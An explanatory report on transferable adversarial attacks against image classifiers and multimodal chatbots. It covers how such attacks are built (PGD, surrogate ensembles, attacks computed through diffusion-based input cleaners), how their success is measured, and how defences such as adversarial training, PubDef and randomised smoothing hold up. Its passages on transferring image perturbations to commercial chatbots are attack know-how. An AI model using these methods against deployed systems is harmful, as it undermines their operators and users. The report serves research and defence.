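# Why transferable attacks are hard to defend against without understanding their root cause

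## What a transfer attack is and how its success is measured

Transfer attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail. An attacker finds an input that makes a model they control fail, then feeds it to a different model whose inner workings they have never seen. Often the second model fails too. Most research uses image classifiers, because a photograph is easy to change by tiny amounts and easy for a person to check afterwards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists well-known failures of attacked vision systems, including stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed-limit signs and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

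### Classifiers, gradients and small changes

An image classifier uses the pixel values of an image to compute a score for each possible label, such as "panda" or "gibbon", and predicts the label with the highest score. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, is a number that is low when the correct label scores well and high when it does not. Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the average loss over many examples.

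An attacker instead keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss. To do this, they need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and the gradient has one entry for each. The sign of an entry shows whether to increase or decrease that value, and its size shows how much a small change in the value would affect the loss.

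An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, fixes what "slightly" means. Take a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of those steps, about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may change all 150,528 values at once, but none of them by more than 8. (Papers call this an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The main alternative, $\ell_2$, caps the overall distance between the two images and so allows a large change to a few pixels. An ε of one kind can't be compared with an ε of the other.)

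The budget is a stand-in for human judgement, but researchers rarely check it against actual people. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), a paper on making transfer attacks harder to see, lists as one of its limitations that it measures visibility with image-quality indices rather than human viewers.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss, and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has gone over the budget, and repeats the process for ten or a hundred steps. The cruder fast gradient sign method takes a single step of the full size ε.

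### Kinds of attack, and training against them

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the target model and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes gradients on a surrogate model, perhaps one they trained or downloaded, and uses the resulting input on the target without further adjustment. Other attacks send the target many queries and improve the input based on its outputs. A pure transfer attack doesn't query the target while building the input, so the target's owner can't detect it from a run of suspicious queries.

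Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. For language models, the most concerning attack is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, consists of attacking the model while it learns and teaching it to answer the attacked inputs correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a contest between two optimisers:

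$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that gives the highest loss for a given image and model. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, the trainer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images and then updates θ on the attacked versions. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model on that data. Projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum, so a low loss is evidence of robustness, not proof. The objective also covers only the model being trained.

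### The discovery of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported in the same paper that these examples transfer between networks. This was surprising because the exact change that fools a network should depend on chance details of its training, which would differ for a second network.

Their clearest test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images in half and trained two networks with different layer sizes on the first half. They trained a third network, with the same design as the first, on the second half. Then they searched for the smallest changes that would make the first network misread every test image, and showed the altered images to the other two. The network with different layer sizes misread 26.2% of them. The network trained on the second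 half misread only 5.9%, compared with about 2% without any attack.

Enlarging the same changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised the error rates to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the same size left every network's error below 3%, so the size of the changes alone could not explain the failures. Something about their direction carried over, even to a network trained on entirely separate data.

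All of these were neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between different learning algorithms. Again using MNIST, they compared a deep neural network with four other methods: logistic regression, which takes weighted sums of the pixels; a support vector machine, which draws the boundary between classes with the widest possible margin; a decision tree, which applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests; and nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar stored examples. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples built on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%.

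Transfer rates varied widely, though. The neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial examples, depending on which machine learning method they were built on, and the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. Both ranges include examples built on the same method as the target. The changes were also large by later standards. For the neural network and logistic regression, ε was 0.25 of the full pixel range, about eight times the 8/255 used in later work. The attack on decision trees could not be tuned to the same strength as the other attacks, so the rates for examples built on trees are not comparable with the rest.

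In the same paper, Papernot and colleagues tested the method on commercial image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They collected labels with 800 queries to each service, trained a logistic regression surrogate on those labels, and built attack images using the surrogate. They used the queries only to train the surrogate, and sent the attack images to the target without adjusting them. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the images and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for why attacks transfer, including near-linear responses, shared fragile features and interference inside compressed representations.

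### The transfer rate and the normalised rate

The transfer rate is the share of attack inputs built using the surrogate that succeed against the target. If the target gets 200 of 1,000 altered images wrong, the rate is 20%.

The measured success rate of a transfer attack depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose that, of 1,000 adversarial images, 800 fool the surrogate and 200 fool the target, and that all 200 are among the 800. The success rate is then 20% of all the images, or 25% of those that fooled the surrogate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate as a conditional probability because a joint probability would also depend on both models' accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate, which would make settings harder to compare. Images that the target would misclassify even without the attack can also distort the rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized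 Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing only on images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

A low transfer rate can also have two quite different causes. The attack may have failed to carry over, or the target may be hard to attack by any route. To separate them, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the same target:

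$$\text{normalised rate} = \frac{\text{transfer rate}}{\text{white-box success rate on the target}}$$

If a transfer attack succeeds on 20% of inputs and a white-box attack on the same target succeeds on 50%, the normalised rate is 0.4, meaning that an attacker who has never seen the target succeeds 40% as often as one with full access. If the white-box attack always succeeded, the same 20% would give a normalised rate of 0.2.

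In their measurements at a budget of 4/255, projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained Swin-B transferred to an adversarially trained ViT-B at a rate of 13.6%. The white-box rate on that ViT-B was 42.0%, so the normalised rate is 0.32. From an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to an ordinary ResNet-50, the transfer rate was 5.6% and the white-box rate was 100%, so the normalised rate is 0.056. Normalising therefore increases the ratio between the two transfer rates from about two and a half to nearly six.

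However, the normalised rate can mislead when the white-box attack in its denominator is weak. The same experiments include OPS, an attack designed specifically for transfer. From an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, OPS reached 8.8% and projected gradient descent 6.8%. But OPS is a much weaker white-box attack on that ResNet-50 (13.4% against 32.2%), so its normalised rate is 0.66, compared with 0.21 for projected gradient descent. Most of that gap comes from OPS's weakness as a white-box attack rather than from better transfer. Gradient masking can also inflate the normalised rate. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for defences that keep a model from revealing meaningful gradients. The white-box attack then fails because it has no useful gradients to follow, but the model's errors remain,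 so the ratio can even rise above 1. A ratio above 1 suggests that the white-box test was too weak.

Older papers often report accuracy under attack, which can be converted to a normalised rate in two ways. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to resist changes of up to 8 out of 255 levels in each colour value. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack and to 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy of the network. Dividing the transfer error rate by the white-box error rate (35.8% by 50.0%) gives a normalised rate of 0.72. Subtracting the 12.7% error on unaltered images from both rates before dividing gives roughly 0.62. Both calculations are valid, but readers comparing papers need to know which one was used.

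### How researchers test transfer now

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest current comparison. It sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families and tests them under common settings. The families change how the attack computes its gradient, transform the image before each step, target the surrogate's internal features, alter the surrogate itself, combine several surrogates, or train a separate network to produce the perturbations. The usual set-up has a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The benchmark tests the attacks on eight ordinary networks and against five defences. Four of the networks, including the surrogate, are convolutional, and the other four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another.

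Here are some of the untargeted success rates, in per cent:

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-size step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Ten small steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
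| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

The first two rows show that a better white-box attack can transfer less well. Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate but cuts the rate on VGG-16 by a third. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the ten-step attack exploits details specific to the surrogate. Much of the later work tries to prevent this overfitting. MEF looks for altered images whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, and OPS applies random transformations and perturbations during its search.

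The scores in the last column, for the adversarially trained network, are harder to interpret. The three simplest attacks all score about 40% there, although their scores differ widely in the other columns. The benchmark's formula counts every wrong answer, and adversarially trained networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, so a good part of that 40% is probably mistakes the network would make without an attack.

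Targeted transfer, where the attacker chooses the wrong answer, is much harder than causing any wrong answer. OPS makes VGG-16 give some wrong answer on 98.8% of images with ten steps, but the chosen wrong answer on only 19.7%, even with 300 steps.

Success rates also vary between laboratories. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured 65.0% for OPS from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer at 16/255, while the benchmark reports 90.6%. They used only images that all their models had classified correctly. The two groups may well also have used different trained versions of the networks, and the benchmark reports that newer published weights for the ResNet family are noticeably more robust than the old ones. It also found that several later gradient-based attacks do worse than an earlier one, VMI-FGSM, when all of them run under the same conditions. It recommends saving attack images as PNG or JPG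 files before testing, because a real attacker would have to send a file and rounding to whole pixel values can remove part of a perturbation.

According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), transfer researchers long used a budget of 16/255 and have been moving to 8/255 and even 4/255, while defence research settled on 8/255 years earlier. The larger budget can overstate transfer, because a large enough distortion lowers any classifier's accuracy whether or not the models share a weakness. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* argues for plotting the success rate against the visibility of the change instead of choosing a single budget. On such a plot, an attack that transfers better also reaches the same success rate with a smaller change to the image.

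## The case that a defence must address the shared cause

Because attacks carry over between models, a developer who hardens one model still has to deal with attacks built on everyone else's. Some researchers conclude that a lasting defence must address whatever the models have in common. The argument has five premises:

1. Separately trained models share weaknesses, so an input that fools one often fools another.
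2. An attacker can find these shared weaknesses by working on other models, without access to the target and without knowing why the models share them.
3. A single-model defence, designed and tested against attacks built on the defended model alone, leaves much of the shared weakness in place.
4. Lasting protection requires removing the shared weakness, because an attacker can always look for new attacks to replace the blocked ones.
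5. Developers cannot reliably remove the weakness without understanding what causes it.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, single-model defences are inadequate against transfer attacks. The stronger conclusion, that lasting protection requires understanding the cause, depends on all five premises.

Researchers can test the first three premises by experiment, and most of the evidence concerns them. Premise 4 depends on what the developer needs. A developer who can certify a model's answers within a given attack budget, or catch attackers by monitoring the wider system, may be able to tolerate the weakness. Premise 5 is the hardest to defend, since developers might remove a weakness by trial and error.

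Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made an early version of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They traced adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, suggested that the kinds of model in use might be intrinsically flawed, and called for training methods that produce more stable models.

### Why single-model defences fall short

Gradient masking can make a model pass its own tests without becoming much safer. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied adversarial training with single-step attacks, a cheap version that researchers were using on large datasets. Single-step training replaces the inner maximum of the adversarial training objective with the loss at $\delta_{\text{step}}$, the change that one gradient computation produces. The training loss can then fall for two reasons. The model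 may have become robust to every permitted change, or its loss may have become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient no longer points towards the damaging changes:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{step}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In that case the attack has become weaker while the model is still easy to fool.

Tramèr and colleagues found this outcome in an Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin's group had trained with single-step attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The single-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained version's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in directions unhelpful to the attacker.

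The adversarially trained network misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. A single-step white-box attack with a budget of 16/256 raised the error rate only to 26.6%, but the same attack computed on four other networks raised it to between 35.2% and 36.3%. The highest rate gives a normalised rate of 1.36, a sign that the white-box test was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues then added a small random step before computing the gradient, to escape the sharply curved region around the image, and the white-box error rate rose to 64.8%.

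Keeping a model's weights secret also denies the attacker its gradients, but a transfer attack doesn't need them. Papernot and colleagues had already fooled Amazon's and Google's hosted classifiers without their weights. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested secrecy more systematically. It assumed an attacker who can download public models but doesn't know the target's weights or training data, can't train a model and can't query the target repeatedly. It combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, and scored each target by its accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. An undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 0.0%. This scoring favours the attacker, who in practice would have to work out which public model to use.

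Training a model on its own attack inputs achieves more. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST digits with a single-step attack and an ε of 0.25 of the pixel range. The original network, which was of the same kind but lacked this training, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. The trained network misclassified 17.9% of attack inputs built against it and 19.6% of those built against the original network. The training greatly reduced transfer from the original network, which counts against the strongest reading of premise 3. But nearly a fifth of the attacks still worked, and the trained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 81.4%.

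A single-step attack is also a weak test of a defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a randomised single-step attack until it classified more than 90% of those inputs correctly, but under a 20-step attack it classified only 18.0% correctly. Training on multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did, was much better at producing real robustness, though other models may still share the errors that remain.

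Developers can also average the outputs of several networks, hoping their individual quirks cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, which set details like the starting weights and the order of the training images. Together, the twelve misread 91.1% of the inputs built against the whole group and 87.9% of those built against just one network. Averaging gave almost no protection, and an attacker who knew one network did nearly as well as one who knew all twelve.

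A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that the gradient of network $i$ on some image, $g_i$, is the sum of a part $s$ that all the networks share and a part $r_i$ of its own. The average over $N$ networks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

If the individual parts are unrelated, their average shrinks as $N$ grows, but $s$ stays the same size. Averaging therefore mainly removes the part of the weakness that doesn't transfer. Twelve networks with the same design and training data probably have a lot in common, so the result may not hold for groups of deliberately different models.

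### Training on other models' attacks

In single-step training, the model can lower its loss by weakening the attacks it trains on. To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the attacks from other models, whose gradients the training can't affect. They called this ensemble adversarial training, although the result is a single network. In each batch, they replaced half of the images with attacked versions, generated using either the network being trained or one of several fixed, pretrained networks.

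They then tested the result with attacks built on three networks that had played no part in the training. These are the error rates on ImageNet, in per cent, at a budget of 16/256:

| Network and training | No attack | Single-step white-box attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
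| Inception v3, own attacks and two other networks' | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, own attacks and three other networks' | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks and two other networks' | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The remedy helped against transfer attacks. Using three outside networks instead of two made little further difference, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attacks from the model being trained, more than from the variety of the attacks. But multi-step white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, still fooled the new networks easily and worked about as well as they had on the network trained only on its own attacks.

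The method did well in a 2017 competition in which entrants attacked each other's defences without querying them. The winning defence used a different technique and averaged 95.3% accuracy, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that if a network resists the attacks it trained on, its error on a future transfer attack is bounded, provided the new attack is not much stronger on average than the old ones.

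Sitawarin and colleagues later extended the idea in their defence, PubDef. They trained an ImageNet classifier on attacks from only three public models, all built with projected gradient descent. It classified 78.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 63.0% under the most damaging of the 264 attacks tested, compared with 36.2% for the best model from conventional adversarial training with the same architecture. Almost none of the 264 attacks had been used in training, and Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the defence still worked because transferable perturbations occupy relatively few directions.

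PubDef is evidence against premise 5, at least for this kind of attacker, since it gave broad protection without any theory of why the attacks transfer. It also illustrates premise 4, because the weakness was still there, and a white-box attack with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. The protection depends on the weights staying secret, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker who trains a private surrogate might get past it.

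### Why attackers don't need to know the cause

Averaging over several models helps an attacker, though it does little for a defender. A perturbation built against several surrogates at once tends to exploit what they have in common, which is also what an unseen target is most likely to share. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested this with five models, building each attack on four and trying it on the fifth. Almost all the attacks transferred when any wrong answer counted as a success. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) searched for a common weakness directly, by looking for an altered image that is close to the best attack on every surrogate and lies in a region where the loss changes little. The attack also worked on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

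Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, explain mathematically why using more surrogates helps. They treat the surrogates as a sample from a large population of possible models, much as training images are a sample of all images. Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L_P(x)$ be the expected loss on the altered image $x$ across the whole population. The best possible transfer attack is the permitted image $x^*$ with the highest expected loss. The transferability error of any other attack is how far it falls short:

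$$TE(x) = L_P(x^*) - L_P(x)$$

If the loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer $y$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$L_P(x) = \big(\bar f(x) - y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\, f(\theta; x)$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the average output of the population. If the correct output is 1 and the models' outputs average −0.5 with a variance of 0.3, the expected loss is 2.25 + 0.3 = 2.55. The attack improves as the average output moves further from the correct answer and as the models' outputs vary more, although an attacker generally can't maximise both at once.

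The attacker can't compute $L_P$, only the average loss over the available surrogates, $L_E$. Yao and colleagues prove that the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between the two:

$$TE(x) \le 2 \sup_{x'} \big|L_P(x') - L_E(x')\big|$$

They then derive a bound on the error that becomes tighter when the surrogates are more numerous, more diverse and, if they overfit, simpler. Their experiments with 54 models support all three recommendations. The proof doesn't depend on why models fail on the same inputs, just as a pollster can estimate average opinion without knowing why people hold their views. Its main form assumes that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates, so it offers less assurance about a very unusual target.

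Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of adding surrogates. They built targeted attacks on up to 64 ordinary image classifiers at a budget of 8/255, and found that the success rate on unseen classifiers roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, until the rate nears 100%. The pattern also held for defended targets. Using many surrogates raised success against adversarially trained networks by more than 20%, and one of the two they tested came from Tramèr and colleagues' method. The earlier guarantee covered only attacks not much stronger than those used in training, and attackers have since found a simple way to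 build stronger ones.

Liu and colleagues also built attacks on twelve public image encoders and tested them on commercial chatbots of 2024. With perturbations of up to 8/255, GPT-4o described the attacker's chosen object in 22% to 58% of the altered images, depending on the object, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 18% to 56%. When they simply averaged the gradients of many ordinary classifiers, the gradients largely cancelled out and the attack stalled. They needed methods that favour directions common to the surrogates' gradients, which suggests that the shared part of the gradient at any one point can be small.

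A defender has more to do than an attacker, who needs only one direction that works. Tramèr and colleagues tested images on an ordinary Inception v3 and, for 30% of them, found more than 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the network. Blocking a few of these would leave many others. But a defender can also use surrogates without a theory, as PubDef does, so the attacker's advantage doesn't by itself establish premise 5.

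### When defences share a weakness

Defences can fail to remove a shared weakness, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that they can also make models' remaining weaknesses more alike, because methods with the same goal leave models sensitive to the same changes. In their threat model, the attacker makes a pure transfer attack from a single surrogate system. This could easily happen if a company keeps its defended system private but uses a published method, and someone has released a working copy.

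The first step was to find a test that could separate shared weaknesses from plain damage to the image, since an untargeted attack at 16/255 can succeed through either. Results at this budget also depend heavily on the surrogate. Attacks made with projected gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks on 6.2% of images on average, while those made the same way on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5%.

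Their main protocol therefore uses a budget of 4/255. The average success rate of OPS, the strongest transfer attack they tested from an ordinary ResNet-50, fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255. The smaller budget must also prevent some real transfer, so they ran a second check at 16/255 that counted only attacks producing a specific wrong answer, which general damage is unlikely to do. OPS averaged 11.7% on that check. They also tested whether a shared architecture is enough for transfer. At 4/255, projected gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images.

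Wang and colleagues compared what different classifiers are sensitive to by making a map for each classifier and image. The map marks each colour value in the image as +1 if raising it would clearly increase the classifier's loss, −1 if raising it would clearly reduce the loss, and 0 if raising it would make almost no difference. They then computed the cosine similarity between different classifiers' maps, which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ordinary classifiers scored near zero with each other and with adversarially trained ones, but adversarially trained classifiers consistently scored above zero with each other.

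Attacks still rarely transferred between the adversarially trained classifiers at a budget of 4/255, with average rates of 5.8% for projected gradient descent and 5.9% for OPS. White-box attacks with projected gradient descent also had limited success on these classifiers (14.2% to 42.0%), so the normalised transfer rates are higher. The classifiers seem to share weaknesses, but any one attack poses little practical danger at this budget.

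The pattern was clearer in systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues attached different image encoders to the same language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attacks built with one adversarially trained encoder, FARE, succeeded on 11.6% of inputs against another, SimCLIP, almost as many as the 12.8% for white-box attacks built with SimCLIP itself. Attacks built with an ordinary encoder succeeded against the adversarially trained ones at most 0.6% of the time.

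Transfer rates were by far the highest against input-cleaning defences, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Wang and colleagues tested eight of them: two filters, JPEG compression, and five that use diffusion models to add noise to the image and then reconstruct it. An ordinary attack that ignored the cleaning step succeeded on 5.0% to 32.8% of images. They then computed the attack through a simplified diffusion cleaner of their own, averaging over five random runs at each step. At 4/255, this attack's success rate ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% across the eight defences, with an average of 79.5%. The reported average of 80.4% also includes the classifier with no cleaning.

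This result is limited because every system used the same ResNet-50 after the cleaning step, and the attacker had that ResNet-50 too. The 80.4% therefore measures how well attacks on a known classifier survive different kinds of cleaning, and an attacker who had to guess the classifier would probably do worse. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't make transfer inevitable. When they replaced their diffusion cleaner with a simple mean filter as the surrogate, the attack's success rate against DiffPure, one of the diffusion defences, fell from 63.6% to 7.4%. So the choice of cleaning step matters, but their experiments don't show how well the attacks would transfer to a different classifier. They also tested transfer only within each family of defences, not, for example, from adversarial training to input cleaning.

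Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found signs of the same problem in a larger collection of classifiers. They took 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and chose 8 of the resulting models as surrogates and 16 as targets. They built attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images at 16/255 and measured how often the targets were still right. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

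| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Lower accuracy means stronger transfer, so adversarially trained surrogates produced better attacks on both kinds of target. Comparisons are fairest within a column, where the targets stay the same. The advantage of an adversarially trained surrogate was about 6 percentage points against ordinary targets and about 35 against adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training thus protected well against attacks from ordinary models but much less against attacks from other adversarially trained models.

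The size of this effect is hard to judge because the attack budget was so large. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of 2/255 and then attacked them with changes eight times as large. Even at 5/255, a white-box attack cut every adversarially trained model's accuracy to 13% or less, so the transfer test was well beyond the range where the training offers real protection. It also used the 16/255 untargeted protocol that Wang and colleagues criticise. Their own results at 4/255 show the same pattern, but at much lower rates.

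Awad and colleagues recommend that developers test both how well a new model resists attacks and how well attacks built on it work against other models. Releasing an adversarially trained model may give attackers a better surrogate, which an evaluation of that model alone would miss.

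## The case that defence can succeed without knowing the cause

Opponents of this argument can accept that separately trained models share weaknesses. They reject premise 4, that lasting protection means removing the shared weakness, and premise 5, that developers can't reliably remove it without understanding it. In their view, a defender needs either a guarantee that no permitted attack will work or a way to make attacks require more resources than most attackers have. Neither requires a theory of why attacks transfer, just as doctors could vaccinate people against smallpox for about a century before anyone discovered viruses.

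A filter can make successful attacks more expensive even if nobody knows why the remaining attacks work. If an attempt costs an attacker 2 dollars and works one time in ten, a success costs 20 dollars on average. If a new filter cuts the success rate to one in a thousand, the average rises to 2,000 dollars.

### A guarantee that covers every source of attack

The best-known guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a more stable one, $g$. To classify an image $x$, the defender makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label:

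$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is Gaussian, and σ sets its typical size in each colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance $R$ of the original:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

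Here $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $p_B$ is the share that get the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.326$. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The radius is an overall ($\ell_2$) distance, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

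The proof is easiest to follow with two labels, A and B. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with the noise. A classifier that labels 99% of the old cloud A therefore can't label most of the new one B. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, in which the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to δ. Even then, the share of the new cloud labelled A is at least

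$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the copies. A shift of 1.16 can reduce A's share to 50%, the point at which A may lose its majority.

The calculation uses only the size of δ, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker found δ with the target's own gradients, with one surrogate or 64, or by luck. The theorem also "assumes nothing about f", in the paper's words, so it holds even if $f$ shares every weakness of other models. It also holds against an attacker who has the weights, a guarantee that none of the defences in the previous section could provide.

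*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared such a guarantee with actual transfer attacks. The target was a smoothed classifier that used a language model to detect network intrusions, and the surrogate was XGBoost, a very different model that combines many decision trees. The target's measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap is an artefact, because the measured figure leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

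### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and can guarantee at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

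Larger radii need more noise, and more noise makes images harder to classify.

The radii are also small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 colour steps in each of 1,000 pixels, but most transfer attacks change nearly every pixel. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by the same amount $t$ gives an overall distance of $t\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388t$. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers a change of only about 0.003 in every value, roughly three-quarters of one colour step. The common budget of 8/255 allows a distance of up to 12.2, about ten times the guaranteed radius.

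Certification is also slow, because the defender can't compute $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time and left at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Predicting a label without certifying it took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The classifier also returns no label when the vote is close, and an attacker working just inside the radius can make this happen often.

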